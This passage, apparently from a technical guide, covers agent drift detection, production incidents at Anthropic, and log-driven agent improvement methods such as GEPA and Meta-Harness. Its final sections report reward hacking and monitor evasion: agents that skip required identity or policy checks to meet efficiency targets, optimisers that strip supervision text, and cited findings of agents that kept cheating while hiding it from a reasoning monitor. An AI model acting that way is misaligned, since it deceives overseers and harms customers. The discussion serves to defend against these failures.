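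The paper's *Agent Stability Index* is a separate contribution, which a company could apply to real logs. It combines 12 measures in four groups, each scaled so that 1 means perfect stability:

| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers, reasoning steps, calibration of confidence |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice of tools, order of calls, arguments |
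| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Agreement, hand-offs, keeping to roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Answer length, new kinds of error, human intervention |

The index indicates drift when the weighted average stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions. Averaging can hide a serious fault. If the stability of arguments fell from 1 to 0 and nothing else changed, the index would be 1 − 0.25/3, or about 0.92. Even if all three tool measures fell to 0, it would be 0.75, which is not below the threshold. The shop would do better to track the measures separately.

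There is evidence for some mechanisms that could cause drift. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether irrelevant personal memories change an agent's tool calls. In one example, the agent remembers that the user skims novels and then chooses a "quick" check instead of a "comprehensive" one before merging a large product catalogue.

They built 105 such scenarios and ran eight models on them with no memories, with neutral memories, and with memories that expressed a preference, such as for speed or thrift. They measured the share of important arguments that changed from the no-memory value to a worse one. Depending on the model, that share was 5% to 12% with neutral memories and 38% to 83% with memories that expressed a preference. The effect could be nearly as large when only a small proportion of the memories expressed a preference.

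Dabas and colleagues describe these as worst cases. They revised each scenario up to four times to increase the effect, and some memories shared words with the tool's settings. When they gave each scenario memories from another one, with no shared wording, the effect shrank to 85% of its original size for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4. The study compares memory conditions side by side, so it doesn't measure how quickly an agent would change as its memory filled up. The results do show why a drift monitor should check arguments, since the agent still calls the right tool.

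Evidence about model updates is easier to misread. Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models, with three to five runs per prompt. Structured output differed most between versions. For example, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt asked for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra fields. These differences could break a program that reads the output, even if the newer model is better overall.

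The researchers also report that one database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, "suggesting silent infrastructure changes". Random variation is at least as likely an explanation. If a prompt succeeds 90% of the time, there is a 41% chance of at least one failure in five runs. The researchers call the test exploratory and say it is unclear how many runs are needed. They also cite a much larger change between March and June 2023, when the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%.

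Some tools check for drift within a single session. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes one for coding agents that compares the user's prompts with sentences describing good and bad habits. It had an AUROC of 0.83 on real Claude Code sessions labelled by a model judge. Because it doesn't score the agent's tool calls, its output is better treated as a warning that the agent might be about to go wrong than as a measurement of changed behaviour.

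### Two periods of degraded Claude quality

The best-documented production cases are in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which describes three faults in the company's servers that overlapped in August and September 2025. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer contexts. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was a compiler bug that could make the software drop the most probable next token.

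User reports led to the investigation. Anthropic's benchmarks had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the company concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. Even if every affected request had failed, a 90% success rate on single-request tasks would have fallen only to 89.3%. Detecting that drop takes about 31,000 runs per version, according to the sample-size formula. On 31 August, after a routine change to how the company distributed traffic, the fault affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. Under the same assumption, about 113 runs from that hour would have been enough to detect it.

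The average also understates what some users experienced. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so the bad answers were concentrated in certain sessions. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems, and it added a test for unexpected characters. Such a test can reveal a rare fault much sooner than an overall success rate can, because a model that is working properly almost never fails it.

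The episode also prompted an independent tracker. According to FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, it runs a selection of SWE-Bench Pro tasks every day and looks for statistically significant declines. With 50 tasks a day and a score near 50%, the margin of error would be about 14 points either way, and pooling a week's results would reduce it to about 5. The tracker always uses the latest release of Claude Code, so a decline could come from a change in either the model or the harness.

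In the second case, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes in the harness and the prompt. The model servers and the API were unaffected, so a customer who ran a gold set through the API would have found nothing wrong.

| Change in 2026 | Checks before release | What exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April: default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Tests showed slightly lower intelligence, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed | User feedback |
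| 26 March to 10 April: a bug deleted earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour | Code reviews and automated tests found nothing | User reports |
| 16 to 20 April: an instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words | Several weeks of tests showed no decline | Broader tests during the investigation |

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like random variation. Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. A normal gold set can't find a fault like the bug that deleted reasoning, because a test run is rarely left idle for an hour. The bug also stopped Claude Code from reusing cached input, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Counting cached tokens in resumed sessions might have helped find the bug, because the count would have fallen suddenly.

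Anthropic removed lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations to find the harmful instruction. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If that was a fall from 80% to 77%, for example, the formula gives about 3,200 runs per version needed to detect it, which helps explain how a smaller set of tests could miss it. The company now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every prompt change and to release risky changes gradually.

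Slow detection hurt the company. Fortune (2026) reported that some heavy users said they had cancelled their subscriptions and that others felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

### A user's analysis of Claude Code logs

One of the complaints came from Stella Laurenzo, who directs AMD's AI group and analyzed 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. According to Claw Times, the average number of times Claude read code before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2, and it increasingly rewrote whole files instead of making small changes. Laurenzo also had an automatic check for bad habits such as stopping too early or asking for needless permission. It had never been triggered before 8 March, but was then triggered about ten times a day for the rest of the month.

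The analysis also covered the model's written thinking, but the log was misleading about it. Boris Cherny (bcherny) of the Claude Code team replied that a change in February had hidden the thinking from the interface and from locally stored transcripts. The model was still thinking, but anyone who measured its thinking from those transcripts would see a sharp decline. Cherny also confirmed two changes to the thinking itself. The model had been deciding how long to think since 9 February, and the default effort had dropped to medium in early March.

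Hiding the thinking shouldn't affect the count of code reads, so the fall in reads is stronger evidence. It could still have a harmless cause, such as easier tasks or a model that already had the relevant files in its context. Laurenzo described the work as very consistent, which makes easier tasks less likely, and the automatic check suggests that the change was for the worse. But the evidence comes from one group's use of the tool, and several things changed within a few weeks. Users could set the effort level themselves, so running the same tasks at high and medium effort would have shown how much of the fall came from the new default.

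## Using logged runs to improve an agent

Developers can use logs to decide how to fix a fault as well as to find it. In run B, the agent read the outdated policy and underpaid the customer, so the shop might make the policy tool return only the current version. It first has to find out whether the fault is common. After the change, it has to check that the fault is gone and nothing else has broken.

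### One repair from log to release

Suppose a shop's staff have labelled 40 failed refund runs. Many end in a wrong amount, but for different reasons, so the staff group them by the earliest error they can confirm.

| Earliest confirmed error | Runs |
|---|---|
| Agent requested the outdated policy | 22 |
| Agent read the current policy but miscalculated | 8 |
| Agent handed the customer to a human without paying | 6 |
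| Other | 4 |

The repair then has five steps:

1. *Choose a cause.* The shop replays several runs from the largest group, once with the policy lookup corrected and once with the original call repeated. If customers get the right amount much more often after the correction, the lookup is worth fixing.
2. *Change one thing.* A developer removes the version argument from `get_policy`, so that it always returns the current policy. The prompt and the model stay the same.
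3. *Rerun the gold set.* The refund task requires the call `get_policy(current)`, which no longer exists. The shop has to update that check, or the grader will fail every run. The outcome check, one refund of 26, stays as it was.
4. *Run a held-out set*, meaning tasks that nobody consulted while designing the fix. Suppose one of them asks about a refund from last year. The new tool can't return the policy that applied then, so the agent fails. The developer adds a separate tool for old policies and tests again with fresh tasks, because this one has now influenced the design.
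5. *Release gradually.* The shop sends 10% of requests to the new version and compares wrong refunds, tool errors and hand-offs with the old one. It restores the old tool if wrong refunds don't fall or if another measure gets worse by more than chance would explain.

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of the second step. A programming agent trying to improve another agent's harness combined structural fixes with prompt edits, and two versions in a row scored worse. The agent suspected the prompt edits, which both versions shared, so it tested the structural fixes without them. It later switched to a change that only added to the harness, and this produced the best version in the search.

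The third step matters because side effects are hard to foresee. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model revise a programming agent's harness over ten rounds. With each edit, the model predicted which tasks would start to pass and which might start to fail. It predicted 51.4% of the tasks that started to pass, but only 11.1% of those that started to fail.

### Where to put the fix

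The shop could try to prevent run B's error in at least six places.

| Place | Change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | State that refunds follow the current policy | The model can still request the wrong version |
| Tool design | Remove the version argument | Some tasks need an old policy |
| Prompt | Tell the agent to read the current policy before any refund | Adds text to every request, and the model may not follow it |
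| Harness check | Block a refund that doesn't match the current policy | Code must be able to work out the right amount |
| Stored lesson | Remind the agent that an outdated policy caused an underpayment | Can become obsolete |
| Model training | Train the model on corrected runs | Expensive and hard to reverse |

The new tool design rules out the wrong lookup, and the harness check stops a wrong payment whatever caused it. The other four changes only make the error less likely. They can still be worth making, since a tool description takes minutes to edit. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached a record score on SWE-bench Verified after the company refined its tool descriptions.

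Lin and colleagues compared several of these places on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks for agents. They added the parts of their improved harness one at a time to the original, which had a single tool. "Middleware" here means code that runs around the model's calls, such as a check before the agent finishes.

| Harness | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Original | 69.7% |
| With new memory only | 75.3% |
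| With new tools only | 73.0% |
| With new middleware only | 71.9% |
| With new system prompt only | 67.4% |
| With all four | 77.0% |

Differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance, so the order is uncertain. The gains also overlap, since the three positive ones add up to 11.1 points but the full harness gained only 7.3. Lin and colleagues attribute this partly to several parts prompting the same final checks, which used up turns on long tasks.

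### Rewriting tools from transcripts

Anthropic used its Claude Code agent to rewrite tools for other agents. The company built evaluation tasks from its own projects, documents and messages, and ran agents on those tasks. Staff then pasted the transcripts into Claude Code, which looked for inefficient tools and confusing descriptions, and revised many tools at once.

Some of the resulting advice concerns tool design. A single `schedule_event` tool that finds a free time and books it can replace three tools for listing users, listing events and creating an event. Replacing random identifiers with readable names made Claude more accurate at retrieving information.

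Anthropic used a held-out test set to check whether the revised tools suited only the tasks in the transcripts. The revisions to its internal Slack and Asana tools improved performance further on the held-out tasks, even over versions written by its researchers. This is good evidence that the changes worked beyond the transcripts Claude had read. But the tasks came from the same company's workspace, so tools for another company would need their own test.

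### How GEPA searches for a better prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, automate prompt editing. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, needs a starting prompt, a set of tasks with a scoring function, and a limit on the number of runs. It puts some tasks in a feedback set, from which it learns, and the rest in a Pareto set, which it uses to compare prompts. It then repeats this cycle:

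1. Choose a prompt from the pool, which at first holds only the starting prompt.
2. Run the agent with that prompt on a small batch of feedback tasks. Record the trajectories, the scores and any text from the grader.
3. Give all this to a language model, which diagnoses the failures and writes a revised prompt.
4. Run the same batch with the revised prompt, and discard it if the average score doesn't improve.
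5. If it does improve, add the revised prompt to the pool and score it on every task in the Pareto set.

When the runs are used up, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the Pareto set. If a system has several prompts, each cycle revises one of them.

The grader's text gives the model more information than a score does. For run B, the text might be "refunded 20, correct amount 26, policy read: outdated", while a score of 0 would not show that the policy was outdated.

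The first step prevents the search from getting stuck on one good prompt. Suppose the pool holds three prompts with these scores:

| Prompt | Late delivery | Damaged goods | Wrong item | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| P1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| P2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 |

A greedy search would always revise P1. GEPA considers only prompts that are best on at least one task, and it removes any that another prompt *dominates*, meaning the other is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. It then picks a prompt at random, with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which that prompt is best. Here it picks P1 two thirds of the time and P2 one third, so P2's better handling of wrong items isn't lost. On four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, this rule gave an average score of 61.28, compared with 54.89 for greedy selection.

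Across the paper's six tasks, GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average score from 45.23 to 54.85, using about 3,900 runs per task. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights, reached 48.91 with 24,000 runs per task. GRPO did better than GEPA on one task, competition mathematics problems (38.00 against 32.00). With GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA raised the average from 53.03 to 65.22.

None of these tasks involves an agent that changes a customer's records, so the results are indirect evidence about a refund agent. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) describes a closer test, in which GEPA rewrote the prompt of a model that reviews another model's tool calls. Two scores on the tool-calling benchmark BFCL rose by 1.5 and 2.8 points, and the prompt became about 4.5 times longer.

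### Successors in 2026

GEPA finishes one proposal before it starts the next, so a search can take hours. *Batching the Reflective Optimization Loop* (2026) extends several prompts in parallel. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) adds a model that filters out tasks whose results are too noisy to learn from. For failed tasks, the model also retrieves earlier successful runs for comparison. The paper reports improvements of up to 21.2% over GEPA and another method on benchmarks that include τ-bench.

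Meta-Harness, the system of Lee and colleagues, edits the harness's code as well as its prompts. Its programming agent can open the code, scores and full logs of every earlier version, and in the most demanding test it read a median of 82 files per round. On a set of text-classification tasks, the amount of log data made a large difference:

| Information available to the search | Median accuracy of proposed versions |
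|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9% |
| Code, scores and full logs | 50.0% |

GEPA's median was 32.6%. These figures come from the tasks used for the search, but the chosen harness also scored 48.6% on separate test tasks, compared with 40.9% for the best earlier design. Summaries gave almost none of the benefit, so a team that plans to improve its agent automatically has reason to store complete logs.

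### Lessons stored between runs

An agent can also carry short written lessons from one run to the next. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* describes dual-polarity memory, a method that keeps separate lists of lessons from successes and failures. The agent works through tasks in blocks of 20. After each block, a language model reviews every run without access to the correct answers and drafts up to two lessons of each kind. Another model call merges the drafts into the existing lists, which are limited to ten lessons each, so old ones have to be combined or dropped. The agent receives both lists during the next block.

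A single run can supply both kinds of lesson. From run A, the model might draft "read the policy before trying a refund" as a lesson from failure and "after a rejected payment, look for the missing fact" as a lesson from success.

Both kinds of lesson raised accuracy. Lessons from successes shortened runs from 6.1 turns to 5.4, while lessons from failures lengthened them slightly, to 6.3. In a further test, an agent received lessons from one simulated user while working for another with mostly different tasks. Its accuracy rose from 72.0% to 75.0%, and to 78.5% when it kept updating the lessons. On an external benchmark of four tool-use fields, the method raised the success rate from 45.0% to 69.8%. The best competing method scored 68.5%, too close to show which is better.

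Silent failures are a danger for this method because the reviewing model does not have the correct answers. It could mistake run B for a success and store the run's error as an example to follow.

Lessons can also become outdated. If the shop stores "late deliveries get 26" and then raises the refund to 28, an agent that follows the lesson will underpay, as in run B. The lesson "Read the amount from the current policy" would remain correct.

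In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) followed one personal repository of notes and scripts for six weeks while AI agents edited it daily. The rules for the agents grew from 4,921 words to 15,122, despite a manual cut. Of 118 recorded failures, 48 were stale documentation, such as a count that no longer matched the files.

Three models then audited a copy of the repository that contained 47 known stale statements. The best, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found 49.6% of them in a single audit, averaged over three attempts. The three audits together found 63.8%. An earlier audit by a language model had found 22 of the 47, which probably made the test easier. The statements were documentation, not stored lessons, so the result is only indirect evidence of how well a model would spot an outdated lesson.

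A separate test replayed five old failures with and without their fixes, three times each. Sonnet 5.5 completed four of the tasks. One failure, a stale count, occurred in all three runs without its automatic check and in neither of the two completed runs with it. In the other three completed tasks, the old failure did not occur even without the fix. Only one of those three tested a written rule, and three runs are too few to show that the rule is unnecessary. But the 30 sessions together took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so larger tests are affordable.

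Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model version made each rule necessary and setting a date to retest the rule. After a model update, the shop could remove a lesson and rerun the task that prompted it. The shop should be slower to delete a lesson that guards against a rare but expensive mistake, because a few successful runs are weak evidence that the updated model no longer makes it.

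### When a monitored signal becomes a target

Every method in this section uses a score to decide which changes to keep. A familiar objection, often called Goodhart's law, is that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target. A score is useful because it usually rises with the quality of the work, but some changes raise the score without improving the work. A search that relies on the score alone will keep these changes too, and it will find more of them as it tries more changes.

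Chance alone can produce such a gain. Suppose the shop tests ten versions of its agent on 50 tasks each, and all ten have a true success rate of 80%. The best of them will score about 88% on average. If the shop reports that version's score, it will claim an improvement of about eight points even though the true success rate hasn't changed.

A search can also overfit to the tasks it uses. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) describes a GEPA prompt that grew from 5 lines to 103 and then 195, mostly by adding named lessons about individual tasks. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the method of Lin and colleagues on a revised Terminal-Bench, leaving out its step of searching outside sources. They used 45 tasks to revise the harness, 10 more to choose a version, and the remaining 34 to test it. The average score of three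 models on the test tasks was 63.2% with both the original harness and the chosen version.

With so few held-out tasks, that test could have missed a gain of a few points. Lin and colleagues report that their harness raised other models' scores by 2.3 to 10.1 points, but on the same tasks they used to develop it. On a different benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, the success rate barely changed (75.2% to 75.6%), while token use fell by 12%. Wang and colleagues did find large gains when an agent adapted its harness to one long, unfamiliar game at a time. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of such games, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 43.3 to 77.5.

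Efficiency targets carry a different risk, because an agent can meet them by skipping necessary calls. If the shop rewards runs with fewer calls, the agent can refund 26 without reading the policy. These refunds will pass the outcome check until the policy changes, and then the agent will underpay every customer. The agent can also skip an identity check, which an outcome check can't detect.

An optimiser can also remove text that people use to supervise the agent. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. The score did not reward the explanation that used to follow the model's reasoning, and the new prompt told the model to output only the final answer.

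Training on the reasoning itself is riskier. If training penalises a model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by not writing about it. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that strong pressure of this kind could produce programming agents that still cheated but no longer revealed it in their reasoning, so the monitor reported fewer problems. Similarly, if the shop scored the reasons its agent writes before each call, the agent might learn to write "I need the current policy" before every lookup, whichever version it requested.

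### Keeping the signals useful

Held-out tasks are the main protection against overfitting, but they become less reliable each time the shop rejects a version because of its held-out score, since the tasks then help choose the agent. The shop therefore needs one set of tasks for choosing between versions and another that it runs only before a release. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) goes further, drawing every training batch from five benchmarks and testing the result on five others.

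New tasks can share a shortcut with the old ones. If the current policy is always first in the gold set's search results, an agent that opens the first result will pass every held-out task too. In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) test for this by changing how tasks are presented but not their answers. On 21 held-out programming tasks, a harness from an existing method scored 8.57 points higher than the original. After they changed the format of the task descriptions and the order of fields in tool results, the gain fell to 3.81 points.

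The loss equals one task out of 21, so it is weak evidence by itself. The difference was clearer in a synthetic test with known shortcuts. When Zhu and colleagues removed the shortcuts, the existing method's harness scored 18.27%. A harness developed with their method, in which a second agent keeps looking for presentation changes that erase the gains, scored 38.30%. The shop could run a simple version of this test by shuffling its search results and renaming a few fields.

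Outcome checks are harder to game than targets such as short runs or confident reports, because an agent can't pass them by changing its style. They need to be combined with rules about required steps, such as the identity check. The shop can compare the number of calls only among runs that pass both. The optimiser must also be unable to alter the graders. Lin and colleagues gave their model read-only access to the grading code and the logs so that it could not raise its score by editing them.

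The remaining protection is to keep some signals out of the optimisation. The shop can score outcomes and required calls but leave the agent's written reasons unscored and use them only to diagnose faults. If a reason shows that the agent misunderstood the policy, the developer can fix the tool without rewarding or penalising the wording. This protection is partial, because training on outcomes can still change how a model reasons, and a developer who repeatedly picks the version with the most reassuring reasons is still selecting for them. Staff should therefore also read a random sample of live runs that were not used to choose the version.
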